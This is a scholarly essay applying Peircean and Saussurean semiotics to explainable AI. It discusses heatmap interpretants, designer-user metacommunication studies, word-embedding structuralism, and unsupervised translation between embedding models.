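Most tests of heatmaps leave out the reader, just as Muşat and Andonie's entropy measure left out the object. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with other maps, and Chapagai and colleagues used the share of colour on the chest as a proxy for a radiologist's judgement. But a map can be an excellent index and still leave its reader with a false belief about the classifier. Judging explanations by their interpretants requires deciding which effect on which reader counts as success.

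### Three interpretants

Peirce divided interpretants in several ways, and the most useful division for explanations is in his 1909 letters to the philosopher of language Victoria Welby and to William James. The *immediate interpretant* is the understanding a sign is fit to produce, before anyone has interpreted it. The *dynamic interpretant* is the effect the sign has on a particular interpreter on a particular occasion. The *final interpretant* is the understanding every interpreter would reach if they considered the sign sufficiently.

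Jiang and Chen write a dynamic interpretant as i = η(s), the value that one reader η returns. The immediate interpretant limits which values a competent reader can return, and the final interpretant is the value on which all readers would converge.

In the example Peirce gives James, Peirce's wife wakes up and asks her husband what sort of day it is. The immediate interpretant is what the question expresses to anyone who knows the language, and the dynamic interpretant is its actual effect on Peirce, who answers her. The final interpretant is her purpose in asking, which is the effect the answer will have on her plans for the day. Peirce told Welby that the final interpretant is the point on which all interpreters converge, which is hard to reconcile with one person's purpose. The difference matters for explanations because people look at the same heatmap for different purposes.

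### One heatmap and three readers

Suppose that a radiologist, a developer and the patient all look at the heatmap, which is warm over the metal marker and cold over the infected lung. A colour key explains that red regions raised the classifier's score and blue regions lowered it. With this key, the immediate interpretant is fairly definite, namely that the corner with the marker raised this score and the lung lowered it, by amounts the shades roughly indicate. That rules out some readings, such as that something is wrong with the patient's shoulder. But it doesn't include why the corner mattered, so a reader who thinks they see the reason in the map has supplied it from elsewhere.

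The radiologist wants to know whether to rely on the score for this patient. Suppose she decides that the overlay must have slipped, ignores the score and reads the X-ray herself. Her belief about the software is false, but her action is right. Both are interpretants of the map, and an experiment that recorded only her diagnosis would miss the false belief. That belief could do harm later, if another map highlights a lung and she assumes that the software is working again.

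The developer wants to know what to repair. The map has one bright patch, which makes the problem look local. He suspects a shortcut, crops the corners off all the training images and retrains the network. He is right about the shortcut, but the repair is probably inadequate, because Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital across most of the image, and these would remain after the cropping.

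The patient wants to know whether she has pneumonia, and perhaps whether a computer program influenced her treatment. She sees a red glow on a picture of her chest. Even if she reads the key correctly, she can't learn either from the map. A sentence from the radiologist would help, for instance, "The program's high score had nothing to do with your lungs, and I disregarded it."

Under the definition Peirce gave Welby, all three readers have the same final interpretant, something like "the network responds to traces of the scanner, because the sickest patients went to particular scanners". Nobody could reach this conclusion by looking at the map for longer, and the claim about the sickest patients is still a guess. Under the definition Peirce gave James, there are three final interpretants, one for each purpose: a decision about a score, a repair that works, and an answer about the patient's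 own health.

### The final interpretant as a standard

The final interpretant is a problematic definition of success because nobody knows what belief unlimited inquiry would produce, so nobody can compare a radiologist's belief with it. There is also no single inquiry to complete, since one map may be used to answer several of the questions that Elisha and colleagues distinguished, and inquiry into each would lead to a different belief.

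So the term "final interpretant" mostly names a standard without specifying it. It still implies that a reading can be wrong even if it satisfies every reader, so neither readers' satisfaction nor their trust in the system can be the measure of a good explanation.

The standard is usable for narrow questions because the inquiry is short. In the classifier described earlier, a cell with the value M(u,v) adds M(u,v)/N to the score z, and the software converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the grid has 49 cells, the marker's cell has the value 49, and z is 0.4, which gives a probability of about 60%. If the developer sets this cell's contribution to zero, z falls by 1 to −0.6 and the probability drops to about 35%. A reader who has understood the map should expect a large drop.

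This test does not tell the two readings apart, because a reader who takes the red patch for diseased tissue will also expect the probability to drop when the patch is excluded. The developer needs a case in which the readings lead to different predictions, such as an X-ray of healthy lungs with the same marker pasted into the corner. A reader who thinks the classifier relies on the marker will expect the probability to rise, while one who thinks the patch showed disease has no reason to expect a change.

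With enough cases of this kind, one can put a number on a reader's understanding. If rⱼ is the probability that the reader predicts for the jth altered image and pⱼ is the one that the classifier actually gives, the reader's average error over n images is

E = (1/n) Σ |rⱼ − pⱼ|.

An explanation has helped if E is lower for readers who saw it than for similar readers who did not. This measure compares readers' dynamic interpretants with a stand-in for the final interpretant, but only on the question of how the classifier would respond to altered images. It suits the developer well and the radiologist fairly well. The patient did not ask that question, so a low E would not show that the explanation had met her needs.

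### The interface as a message

Someone decided to show the three readers the same picture, and *semiotic engineering*, a theory that the Brazilian researcher Clarisse de Souza set out in a 2005 book, is about the people who make such decisions. It treats an interface as a message from a system's designers to its users about what the system does, for whom, and how to use it. De Souza calls this *metacommunication*, because the message is about how users can communicate with the system. The designers aren't present when users receive the message, which comes piece by piece through labels, buttons and the system's responses.

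Followers of the theory write the message using a first-person template. In it, the designer tells the user who the designer thinks they are and what they want or need to do, how, and why. The designer then presents the system built for those needs and describes how to use it and for what range of purposes.

An honest version of the template for a heatmap might read: "You are an engineer who wants to find out why a network makes mistakes. I have therefore built you a picture of the regions that raised or lowered a score, and you should use it to form guesses that you then test." A hospital that puts the same heatmap into its viewing software sends this message to radiologists, and perhaps to patients, but it fits neither group. The template makes this mismatch easier to see than a description of the heatmap's mathematics would.

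The theory is less comfortable with trained networks than with ordinary software. The designer of a word processor decides what each button does and can therefore tell the user. No one decided that a pneumonia classifier should respond to a metal marker, so no designer could have put that into a message. Designers choose the type of explanation, the colours, the key and the occasion, and the computation then supplies content that they don't know in advance. In *O problema da explicação em Inteligência Artificial* ("The problem of explanation in artificial intelligence"), Carbonera, Gonçalves and de Souza (2018) maintain that systems only calculate the effects of patterns in information, under instructions that people set directly or indirectly. The word "indirectly" has to cover a great deal here, including everything the network picked up in training. (Whether a machine could itself be an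 interpreter is a separate dispute, and sociologists such as Elena Esposito, who follows Niklas Luhmann, treat explanation as communication without giving the designer this role.)

### The argument that research leaves the reader out

Carbonera and colleagues argue chiefly that technical research on explanation has neglected the people who are supposed to understand the result. They argue that too few studies examine which meanings should be preserved through a system's chain of computations, and for whom they are meaningful. Most papers propose a method, rely on an unstated definition of explanation, and do not address its social side.

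The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could show the rules they had applied, such as a rule that a patient's blood circulation is acceptable if heart rate, pulse and blood pressure are. Bayesian networks, which date from 1985, linked events with intelligible names, such as "rain" and "wet grass". In both cases, people had chosen the terms. A deep network learns its own distinguishing features, which may not match anything a person could notice or name.

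Carbonera and colleagues take their illustration from a story by Umberto Eco, in which visitors from Earth get dysentery from drinking a liquid that the inhabitants of another planet call "water". The inhabitants also describe their experiences as neural states. A human might report seeing something that looked like an elephant and concluding that it must have been a mastodon, because no elephants live on that continent. An inhabitant would report having had G-412 together with F-11, and then S-147. Carbonera and colleagues compare this to the rule traces of expert systems, which had a logical structure but used terms from a particular code. They think explanations of black-box models are worse, because these also lose the logical structure and only list what occurred together. A list of numbered, unlabeled features from a sparse autoencoder would be a good present-day example.

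The claim is too strong as a description of the whole field. Their own history includes a study from 2000 in which Herlocker and colleagues compared formats for explaining film recommendations. Users preferred simple ones, such as a friend's rating or the presence of a favourite actor, to estimates of the model's confidence. A 2018 literature review by Abdul and colleagues gives firmer evidence for the claim in interpretable machine learning. *Mediation Challenges and Socio-Technical Gaps for Explainable Deep Learning Applications* (Brandão, Carbonera and colleagues, 2019) cites the review's analysis of 289 core papers and 12,412 publications that cited them. Researchers in interpretable machine learning appeared to validate their methods mainly on commonly available datasets, whereas designers of other intelligent systems emphasised real users and situations much more. Both papers are from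 2018, so they describe the field as it was then.

A more serious problem is the goal Carbonera and colleagues set for explanations. They describe a process in which the person and the system form expectations about each other, which ideally leads to persuasion and so to trust. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it is plausible. But a faithful explanation of the pneumonia classifier ought to *reduce* a radiologist's trust in it, which would look like failed communication by their description. Peirce's final interpretant is a better guide here than their account because it depends on where inquiry would lead, not on whether the reader is convinced.

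They also concede that many researchers find the language of semiotics unpleasant and sometimes incomprehensible, which is an important problem for a theory of communication.

### Experts who build for voters

If explanations are messages from designers, it matters what designers know about the people who receive them. Brandão and colleagues investigated this at an industrial research laboratory. They surveyed fifteen machine learning experts, twelve men and three women. Fourteen said that solving problems or finding applications motivated their work. Seven took part in a practical exercise, two in pilot tests and five in the final study. Of those five, four had doctorates and one was studying for one.

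The exercise concerned BackSys, an imaginary backup for the electronic voting system in the experts' own country. If the voting machines failed, people would write their candidates' numbers on paper forms and BackSys would read them. The experts had to build the part that recognizes handwritten digits. They used Keras, a programming library they knew well, and could choose MNIST or any other dataset. Afterwards they gave interviews that averaged 47 minutes, starting with their spontaneous reactions and ending with questions about the people who would use BackSys or depend on it.

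At first the experts talked mainly about Keras, MNIST and accuracy. All five had used MNIST, and none had asked about other data. One said he had skimmed the scenario for keywords and remembered only Keras and MNIST. But another noticed that MNIST might not suit the country's voters, because people in different regions write digits differently.

The participants had more trouble with the later questions. When asked what might surprise people or make them suspicious, several hesitated or said they didn't know. They often said an unnamed "someone" should handle the problem. One would have asked for a person from marketing or sales who understood some statistics, and another wanted someone to decide about ballots for which the system's output was uncertain. One laughed and said it would be annoying to explain all this to a lay person. They mostly expected accuracy figures to win users' trust.

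An accuracy figure is also a sign, and its interpretant depends on the reader. One expert reassured himself that MNIST, a dataset that contains no ballots, has been completely solved with more than 99% accuracy. If a system reads 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it misreads about 2% of two-digit votes for president, because 0.99² is roughly 0.98. Under the scenario's rules, a vote is invalid if the system can't recognize its content, while a digit confused with another may give the vote to a different candidate. An engineer may take 99% to mean that the problem is solved, while a voter could reasonably take it to mean that the system will miscount thousands of votes.

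Brandão and colleagues conclude that the experts preferred to defer questions about what their work means to others, and that they need mediators to reach users. Part of this result probably comes from the exercise, since the instructions asked for a digit recognizer and offered MNIST, which made a technical first reaction sensible. The experts did discuss voters once someone asked. At a seminar where the team presented its conclusions, one participant said that he had been unaware of how technical his view was. The study is better evidence of what experts attend to unprompted than of what they can consider. The team says that it cannot generalize from this group and that it heard nothing from users.

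The paper ends with three challenges for research, which are to determine whether training datasets represent the reality of users, whether datasets can move from one context to another, and whether a model's learning transfers between intended uses. These are good questions, but they concern the relation between data and the world (the sign and its object), while the gap found in the interviews was between designers and readers. Brandão and colleagues acknowledge that they left the mediator's role in communication for later work.

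### Tools that make designers think about readers

In *Designer-User Communication for XAI*, Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) tried out the message template as a mediator, using the case of MarIANA, a chatbot for people who care for older adults with high blood pressure at home. In their scenario, a health professional on a night shift receives a notification that MarIANA is "80% confident" that he needs to contact the caregiver of João, a patient whose blood pressure is "exponentially high". He has to decide whether to act at once.

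The system's designer filled in the template and discussed it with an advocate for the users. The designer pictured the reader as a nurse who has more than 20 home-care patients, works shifts at a regional hospital, and often has to deal with notifications while doing something else. This nurse needs the patient's blood pressure history, current medication, notes from the last visit and a list of the features that triggered the alert. The designer therefore proposed a dashboard that opens with a possible cause and the evidence for it, gives access to the details, and lets the nurse comment on the explanation.

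In this one case, the exercise led the designer to reconsider earlier decisions and change the design. The pandemic prevented nurses from taking part, so the nurse in the message is the designer's own idea of a nurse. The exercise specified what the dashboard should be fit to convey, its immediate interpretant, but produced no evidence about its dynamic interpretant, the effect it actually has on a reader. A tired reader could take "80% confident" in the notification as the chance that João is in danger, the share of past alerts that were justified, or a polite way of saying "probably". The designer's message concerned the dashboard that follows the alert, and a discussion of what nurses need can easily overlook how they will interpret the alert's existing wording.

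*Evaluating the Extended Metacommunication Template as an epistemic tool* (Barbosa, 2022) describes a later version of the template, expanded to 19 questions in four stages: analysis, design, implementation, and monitoring after release. Designers answer in the first person and address the user as "you". The questions include what they know or don't know about "you", how they know it, what they don't want "you" to use the system for, and which ethical issues their answers raise. Barbosa argues that this form of address keeps designers thinking about the people affected and exposes gaps in their own knowledge. Plain language also lets people without technical training join the discussion.

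Barbosa also describes a study to evaluate the template. Each participant has at least an undergraduate's understanding of machine learning and takes part in two online sessions, one with the template and one with a *Model Card*, a standard form with nine fields for documenting a model. One task concerns a system that decides on loans to maximize a bank's profit, and the other concerns a system that grades university applicants for a selection committee. The order of tools and tasks varies between groups. Participants think aloud as they write and answer questions after each session. *Investigating the Extended Metacommunication Template* (2023), by Barbosa, Nunes and colleagues, appears to be the published account of these sessions. They analysed 12 hours of recordings from eight interviews, using 62 codes, and identified five themes. They judge that the template "shows promise" for encouraging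 ethical reflection, because its language draws attention to the developers' power over the system and its consequences. They add that its use in real projects needs further study.

Two features of the template limit what it can contribute to explanation. First, participants received no separate principle about people being able to understand a system, because Barbosa interprets this demand as a matter of good communication, which the template as a whole already promotes. Second, the questions about actual readers come in the last stage, when designers ask how much of their vision is reflected in the system's actual use and what unanticipated effects it has had. In a speculative session the system doesn't exist, so participants can only imagine the answers.

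*MOREXAI* (Carvalho, 2022) proposes a structured discussion in which a mediator takes developers and users through questions about data, model and explanations. Carvalho tested it on a system to recommend public services in an app run by the Brazilian state of Ceará. The system's developers had more than 130,000 records of how people used the app over three months. Two developers and three users met online twice, once for an hour and once for an hour and a half.

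The developers said beforehand that they had not yet thought about explanations. Carvalho concluded from the discussion that explanations were required to be short, free of technical terms and close to the recommendation, and to show which data led to it. The users weren't interested in how the algorithm works as long as its recommendations were good and it used no sensitive data.

The meetings suggest that such a list is an unreliable guide to what readers need, because what people say they want to know evidently depends on how they are asked. When the mediator asked about measures of a model's quality, the users said they didn't look for such information. When a developer then mentioned the match scores on Netflix and shopping sites, they agreed that they did check those.

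The other episode concerned fairness. The data included the make and model of each person's phone, and the developers had considered using it to estimate economic status. One developer agreed that the system could therefore recommend different services to richer and poorer people, and they had no plan to prevent this. The users found it hard to follow how such a bias could arise, and the mediator had to explain it. An explanation could meet the listed requirements by saying, "We recommended this service because of your phone model and the services you have used." This would be short, free of jargon and true, but only a reader who knows that phones are a sign of income, and that the system may treat them as one, would see the possible bias. Understanding the explanation again requires collateral experience, and here the users said they didn't want the information that would provide it.

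Carvalho also reports that participants changed their views. One developer said he tended to forget he was building for people, and the other said he intended to change how he worked. Both spoke in a group discussion led by the researcher who had designed the method, so some politeness is likely. Of the three users, one was studying computer engineering and another was taking a master's degree in computing, so they do not represent the public well. The project produced no explanation interface, so none of the three users read the kind of explanation they had helped to specify.

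### Reflection or understanding

These studies are weak evidence that semiotic engineering leads to better explanations. The samples range from one designer and an advocate to fifteen survey respondents, and nearly all the data come from what people said in interviews or discussions. Small samples are normal in qualitative research and can be enough to discover a problem that nobody had thought to look for. Brandão and colleagues present their work as a contribution to building theory, and it succeeds as that. The more serious gap is that none of these studies compared what readers understood with and without an explanation. The field has so far mostly studied designers, even though it began by criticizing others for leaving out the interpreter.

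Defenders can reply that this criticism misjudges the purpose of the tools. Barbosa calls the template an *epistemic tool*, meaning that it should help designers examine their own assumptions, and does not claim that it yields finished explanations. No one can foresee every use of a system, but developers could have foreseen some of the harms of social media, such as abuse, if they had stopped to think. A tool that makes them think about such harms is useful whatever they go on to build. Barbosa also acknowledges that templates have limits, such as being unable to give junior team members as much say as their managers.

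The reply is fair, and the studies give it some support. In semiotic terms, the template is itself a sign, the designers are its readers, and their reflections are its dynamic interpretants, which the sessions recorded in some detail. But reflection is a reason to expect better explanations only if designers who reflect build something different and readers understand the result better. Ferreira and Monteiro offer one example of the first condition. There is no evidence here for the second, and it could easily fail. A designer who reflects on a busy nurse may well produce a shorter and more reassuring dashboard, and the nurse may then trust alerts that need checking.

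It is also unclear whether semiotics is responsible for the reflection, since almost any hour spent on questions about users might make a developer think about them. Barbosa's pairing of the template with the Model Card is the right kind of design for testing this, and one could extend it to readers. Several teams would each design an explanation for the same faulty classifier, half after working with the template and half after working with a Model Card. Radiologists who had no part in the design would then use these explanations to predict the classifier's behaviour on altered images, which gives each radiologist an error E. The experiment would need about 64 readers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two, and more if readers of the same team's design tend to make the same mistakes.

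## Meaning as position in a system of differences

Saussure defined a sign's *value* as its position among the other signs in its language. English speakers call the animal a sheep and its meat mutton, while French speakers use *mouton* for both. Saussure held that "sheep" and *mouton* therefore differ in value, even when two speakers use them for the same animal, because English has a separate word for the meat and French does not. Peirce's followers, by contrast, ask what a sign stands for and what effect it has on its reader.

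If meaning is nothing more than value, what a word means in a trained model is much easier to explain. Researchers can measure the distances between the model's vectors, and a complete table of those distances would fully describe what its words mean. Such tables help researchers see how models resemble one another, but they help much less in working out what the models' parts stand for.

### From differences to word vectors

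In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed what became known as the *distributional hypothesis*, that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so someone who knew neither word could work out from a large collection of texts that their meanings are similar.

Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, explains that the distributional hypothesis is vague about what meaning is. On a weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever it is, correlates with how people use the word. On a strong reading, the pattern of use *is* the meaning. Only the strong reading is structuralist, because the weak one treats use only as evidence of meaning.

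*Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* (Gastaldi, 2021) describes how word2vec turns the hypothesis into numbers. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released the program in 2013. Earlier systems gave each word a *one-hot* vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. If "house" is word 542 of 3 million, its only 1 is in place 542. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so they distinguish words without representing how the words differ.

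Word2vec replaces them with shorter vectors, typically of 300 numbers. In one version, a small network takes a word w and predicts the words around it. If v(w) is the vector for w, and u(c) is a second vector that the network keeps for each context word c, the predicted probability of finding c near w is

P(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σₓ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. The vectors start out random. Training compares each prediction with the words that actually occur in the text and adjusts the vectors to reduce the error.

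The individual coordinates have no meaning in this formula. Rotating every u and every v in the same way doesn't change the products u · v, so the predictions stay the same. Only the arrangement of the vectors matters, which is close to Saussure's idea of value. The match is imperfect because one can also stretch all the v in one direction and shrink all the u in that direction by the same factor, which changes the angles between words but not the predictions. Training therefore constrains how words relate to contexts, but the distance between two words depends partly on which of many equally good solutions the program reaches.

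Engineers often justify word vectors by saying that meaning is use. Gastaldi contrasts this with what the program does, which amounts to compressing a huge table of words and their contexts. He traces the resulting picture of language through Harris back to Saussure and the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev. Leif Weatherby, whom the essay *Computation and its Connotations* discusses, calls this picture Saussure's "differential hypothesis" and applies it to large language models.

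Arseniev-Koehler, who is more cautious, identifies three premises in structuralism: meaning is relational, a coherent system lies behind people's inconsistent usage, and researchers can study this system as a snapshot in time. She argues that how far word vectors put these premises into practice depends on the algorithm, how researchers use it and what they take "meaning" to be. Word2vec gives each word form a single vector, so "bank" gets one position for both rivers and money. This design builds in the premise of coherence, which critics of structuralism had long disputed.

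### The structural map

Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, turn the relational premise into a definition that covers everything from word counts to large language models. Let S be a set of symbols, such as words or documents. A *representation* R assigns data R[s] to each symbol s, for example a vector, and d measures how far apart two such items are. The *structural map* takes these choices to the set of all pairwise distances:

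f(S | R, d) = { d(R[sᵢ], R[sⱼ]) : sᵢ, sⱼ ∈ S, i ≠ j }.

In their framework, this set is the meaning of S according to R and d. It forms a network in which each symbol is a labelled point and each link has a distance. Because the network leaves out the coordinates, it can be used to compare models with different numbers of dimensions.

A representation usually results from a series of decisions. A researcher may convert documents to lower case, remove common words and count the rest. Stine and Deitrick call such a sequence of steps a *representation map* and write it θ, so the structure becomes f(S | θR, d). If a second researcher follows the same steps and then compresses the table of counts, any difference between the two structures must come from the compression.

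Two models are *structurally equivalent*, for a given S and d, if they give the same distances. Suppose model A assigns the vectors dog = (5, 0), cat = (4, 3) and bus = (0, 5), while model B assigns dog = (0, 5), cat = (−6, 8) and bus = (−5, 0). No word has the same coordinates in both models. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between them.

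| Pair | Cosine, A | Cosine, B | Euclidean, A | Euclidean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.16 | 6.71 |
| cat–bus | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.47 | 8.06 |
| dog–bus | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, with the vector for "cat" doubled in length. The models are equivalent under cosine distance, but the doubling makes them differ under Euclidean distance, even in which pair of words is furthest apart. Whether "cat" has the same meaning in both models therefore depends on whether the researcher counts a vector's length as part of a word's meaning, which the vectors alone don't determine.

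Vectors that are not equivalent in this sense can still be equivalent for a network that uses them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks can easily undo a stretching or rotation of their vectors. A stretched copy of model A would have different cosine distances, but a later layer could use it just as well.

### Models and modelling decisions as signs

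Stine and Deitrick present their framework as an application of Peirce's theory of signs. In their version, the representation R is the sign, the structure f(S | R, d) is its object, and the distance measure d is its interpreter. They compare R to exposed film and d to the process of developing it, since one film can yield several different photographs. The triad is unusual because its interpreter is a formula and its object consists entirely of relations between signs, so the framework uses Peirce's vocabulary to express Saussure's theory of meaning.

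They then treat the models themselves as signs. Their reason is practical. A scholar who studies a culture through its texts has no answer key, so no accuracy score can show which model reads the texts correctly. The scholar can still learn what a model contributes by comparing its results with those of other models. Let Σ be a set of alternatives for one decision, such as several ways of compressing the data, let Φ be everything the researcher keeps fixed, and let δ measure how much two structures differ. The meaning of the alternatives is then

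f(Σ | Φ, δ) = { δ(Φ[σᵢ], Φ[σⱼ]) : σᵢ, σⱼ ∈ Σ },

where Φ[σ] is the structure that results from alternative σ. A decision has meaning here in the way "sheep" does, through its contrast with what someone could have chosen instead. If all the alternatives give identical structures, Stine and Deitrick call the decision "meaningless".

They illustrate this with 24,378 album reviews from Pitchfork. They trained *topic models*, which describe each review as a mixture of k topics, using nine values of k from 5 to 1,000. For each value, they trained ten models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting point. They computed the distances between 1,000 of the reviews in each of the 90 models and compared the resulting structures by Procrustes distance, which measures how much two structures differ after they are shifted, rotated and rescaled to fit each other as closely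 as possible.

Changing only the seed produced an average difference of 0.333 with 5 topics and 0.249 with 200, while the trained models differed from structures of random numbers by 0.92 or more. The seed therefore mattered far less than the texts, but it still had some effect. Choosing between 100 and 200 topics mattered little more than the seed. Models with 100 topics differed from models with 200 by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.26 among the 100-topic models and 0.25 among the 200-topic models. Using a correlation instead of the Procrustes distance would have given nearly the same results, since the two measures agreed almost perfectly across 4,005 pairs of models (a correlation of −0.99, which is negative because one measures difference and the other similarity).

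This helps anyone who explains a model by describing its geometry, because a pattern that disappears with a new seed is a poor basis for an explanation. But you can't tell from a difference of 0.333 which reviews moved, or which of two structures is closer to how the reviewers thought about music. Stine and Deitrick leave interpreting the structures to later work.

### Swapped labels and Newman's objection

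If a model places "hot" and "cold" at distance 1 from each other and "lukewarm" at distance 0.5 from both, swapping the vectors for "hot" and "cold" leaves every distance unchanged. The original and altered models are therefore equivalent under the structural map. But a heating system that switches on whenever its input is close to the original vector for "cold" will, after the swap, switch on when the input is "hot".

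A strict structuralist can accept this result and say that, within these three words, "hot" and "cold" have mirror-image values. Adding more words may also break the symmetry. In the example with the dog, the cat and the bus, all three distances are different, so one could erase the labels and still identify each point by its distances from the other two. One-hot vectors, at the opposite extreme, are all the same distance apart, so any label could go on any point. The seriousness of the problem depends on how symmetric a model's vectors are, which is an empirical question.

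The British mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection in 1928 that doesn't depend on symmetry. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things can be said to have any given structure.

The proof pairs three coins with the words "dog", "cat" and "bus", in that order. It then defines a relation between the coins by copying the distances between the words, so that the first two coins are 0.2 "apart", and so on. Under this relation, the coins have exactly the same structure as the words. The statement that *some* relation among the coins has this structure is therefore true, but it implies only that there are at least three coins. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

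Saying that the geometry of word vectors matches the structure of the world is therefore empty unless one specifies which relations in the world are meant. (Unrestricted mappings from a network to an explanation are trivial for a similar reason.) In a study that Arseniev-Koehler cites, Garg and colleagues did specify a relation. They compared how close the vectors of occupations were to those of words for women or men with the proportion of women in each occupation according to the US census, and found correlations of around 0.9. The census takers had defined their relation without looking at word vectors, so the match could have failed. But the comparison also relied on collateral experience from outside the geometry, because someone had to know that the word "nurse" goes with the census figure for nurses.

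### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that the vectors of two models can often be matched without knowing any matching pairs in advance. This would be impossible if the geometry of real models were as symmetrical as the example with "hot" and "cold". The researchers trained a translator called vec2vec on two models' embeddings of whole passages. Each model had processed a million passages from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, and the two sets had no passages in common.

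The translator sends a vector through an input adapter for the first model, a shared network, and an output adapter for the second. Since there are no correct answers to learn from, its training relies on indirect constraints:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this difficult.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
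- The products between pairs of vectors, which measure their similarity, should survive translation.

The round-trip constraint can't rule out swapped labels, because a translator could swap "hot" and "cold" on the way out and swap them back on the return. The constraint on pairs comes closest to the structural map. When Jha and colleagues removed it for one pair of models, the share of passages whose correct vector was the closest match fell from 91% to 0%. Removing the round-trip constraint was just as damaging, so the relations between vectors were necessary but not sufficient for this translator.

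Some of the models had the same underlying architecture, and their vectors mostly matched without translation, so the pairs with different architectures are a better test. The table shows how often the correct vector was the closest to the translated one, from the worst pair to the best.

| Test material | Candidates | Correct match closest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
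| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP, a model of images and text | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Guessing would be right about once in 8,192 attempts, so even some of the weak results are far above chance. The cosine similarities between translated and correct vectors are less informative, because a baseline method that hardly ever found the right match still reached 0.85 for one pair of unrelated models. The paper's introduction also reports a similarity of up to 0.96, but the highest value in its results table is 0.92, for two models whose vectors already matched without translation.

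Training was also unreliable. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts. Someone without matching pairs would struggle to tell which attempt was best. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, therefore reported averages when they retested vec2vec. They measured the proportion of candidates that lay closer to the translated vector than the correct one did, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. Across ten pairs of text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41.

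A simpler method has done much better. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves their similarities. If a(i, j) is the similarity of clusters i and j in one model and b(i, j) the similarity in the other, the method looks for the reordering π that maximizes

Σ a(i, j) · b(π(i), π(j)).

For the three animals and vehicles, the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the correct pairing scores 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00, counting each pair once. Exchanging the dog and the bus scores 0.96, close enough that a little noise could reverse the result. For "hot", "cold" and "lukewarm", the correct pairing scores 0.5, and so does the one that exchanges "hot" and "cold". No amount of data about these three words would break the tie.

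Dar conjectures that the similarities in real models are enough to determine the pairing uniquely. To reduce the effect of noise, he repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and pools the results, then finds a rotation that carries one set of vectors onto the other and refines it. The method used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. The correct vector was the closest in 96–100% of cases for all twenty translations. One pair of models needed 30 clusters because the method often settled on a worse solution with 20. Schnaus and colleagues confirmed the result with an average score of 0.0003. The geometry of these models evidently has few of the symmetries that would allow labels to be swapped, at least among models that had all processed the same kind of text.

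### What two aligned models have in common

These results don't answer Newman's objection. Jha and Dar could match the models because they specified in advance that the relation on both sides was the similarity of vectors. The match shows that two models arrange passages in nearly the same way, but not that the arrangement corresponds to anything else.

Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of emails from one model into the space of another and, for some pairs of models, recovered information about as many as 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. This is a serious privacy risk for anyone who stores such vectors. But the attacker could read the translated vectors only because the second model was available and could turn any chosen text into a vector, which provided vectors labeled with known text. Without such labels from either model, the attacker could have matched the two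 sets of vectors but would not have known what either was about.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because a popular error about juncos that both models had learned would translate perfectly from one to the other. Agreement does make it less likely that the geometry is an accident of a particular architecture or random seed.

Matching text with photographs looks more promising, because light from a real dog helps produce a photograph of it. Schnaus and colleagues tried this with seven image models and three language models, using an improved version of Dar's method. Their average score was 0.154 (lower is better), compared with 0.223 for Dar's original method and 0.0006 for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, the average was 0.236. The alignment was good for broad categories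 and types of scene but poor for details. The team used it to sort small pictures into ten categories without any labelled examples, with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

So the geometry of a language model has something in common with the geometry of pictures, which Newman's argument gives no reason to expect. It is harder to find out whether a given pair of models has enough in common to be aligned. Across seven scientific fields, a standard measure of geometric similarity accounted for 69% of the variation in how well the alignment worked, but computing it requires paired samples. Schnaus and colleagues say they can't yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two models can be aligned. Even their scores for images and text depended on people who had looked at each photograph and described it.

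## Mapping rules from a model to an explanation

To make the numbers inside a model understandable to a person, someone has to provide a *mapping rule*, which assigns parts or states of the model to items in that person's vocabulary. The rule is needed because the model's geometry alone doesn't reveal what its vectors stand for. The structural map is one such rule, for readers who think in distances. Most rules for explaining models use image regions, words or a short formula instead.

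### What a mapping rule has to specify

For a model f and an input x, a mapping rule r returns an explanation

e = r(f, x, q),

where q stands for the settings that someone has to choose, such as the size of the patches in a photograph or the colour that covers a hidden patch. A full statement of the rule specifies what it takes in, what it gives out, what it drops, and what a reader has to know to read the result.

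| Rule | Takes in | Gives out | Drops | Reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of contributions | Late activations and final weights for one image | A number for each cell | Which channels contributed, and all earlier layers | The colour key, and which class the map is for |
| Local surrogate (LIME) | The network's scores for many altered copies of one image | A coefficient for each patch | Internal states, and the joint effects of patches | How the software cut and covered the patches |
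| Probe | One layer's activations | A property, such as the hospital | Whether the network uses the property | How often guessing would be right |
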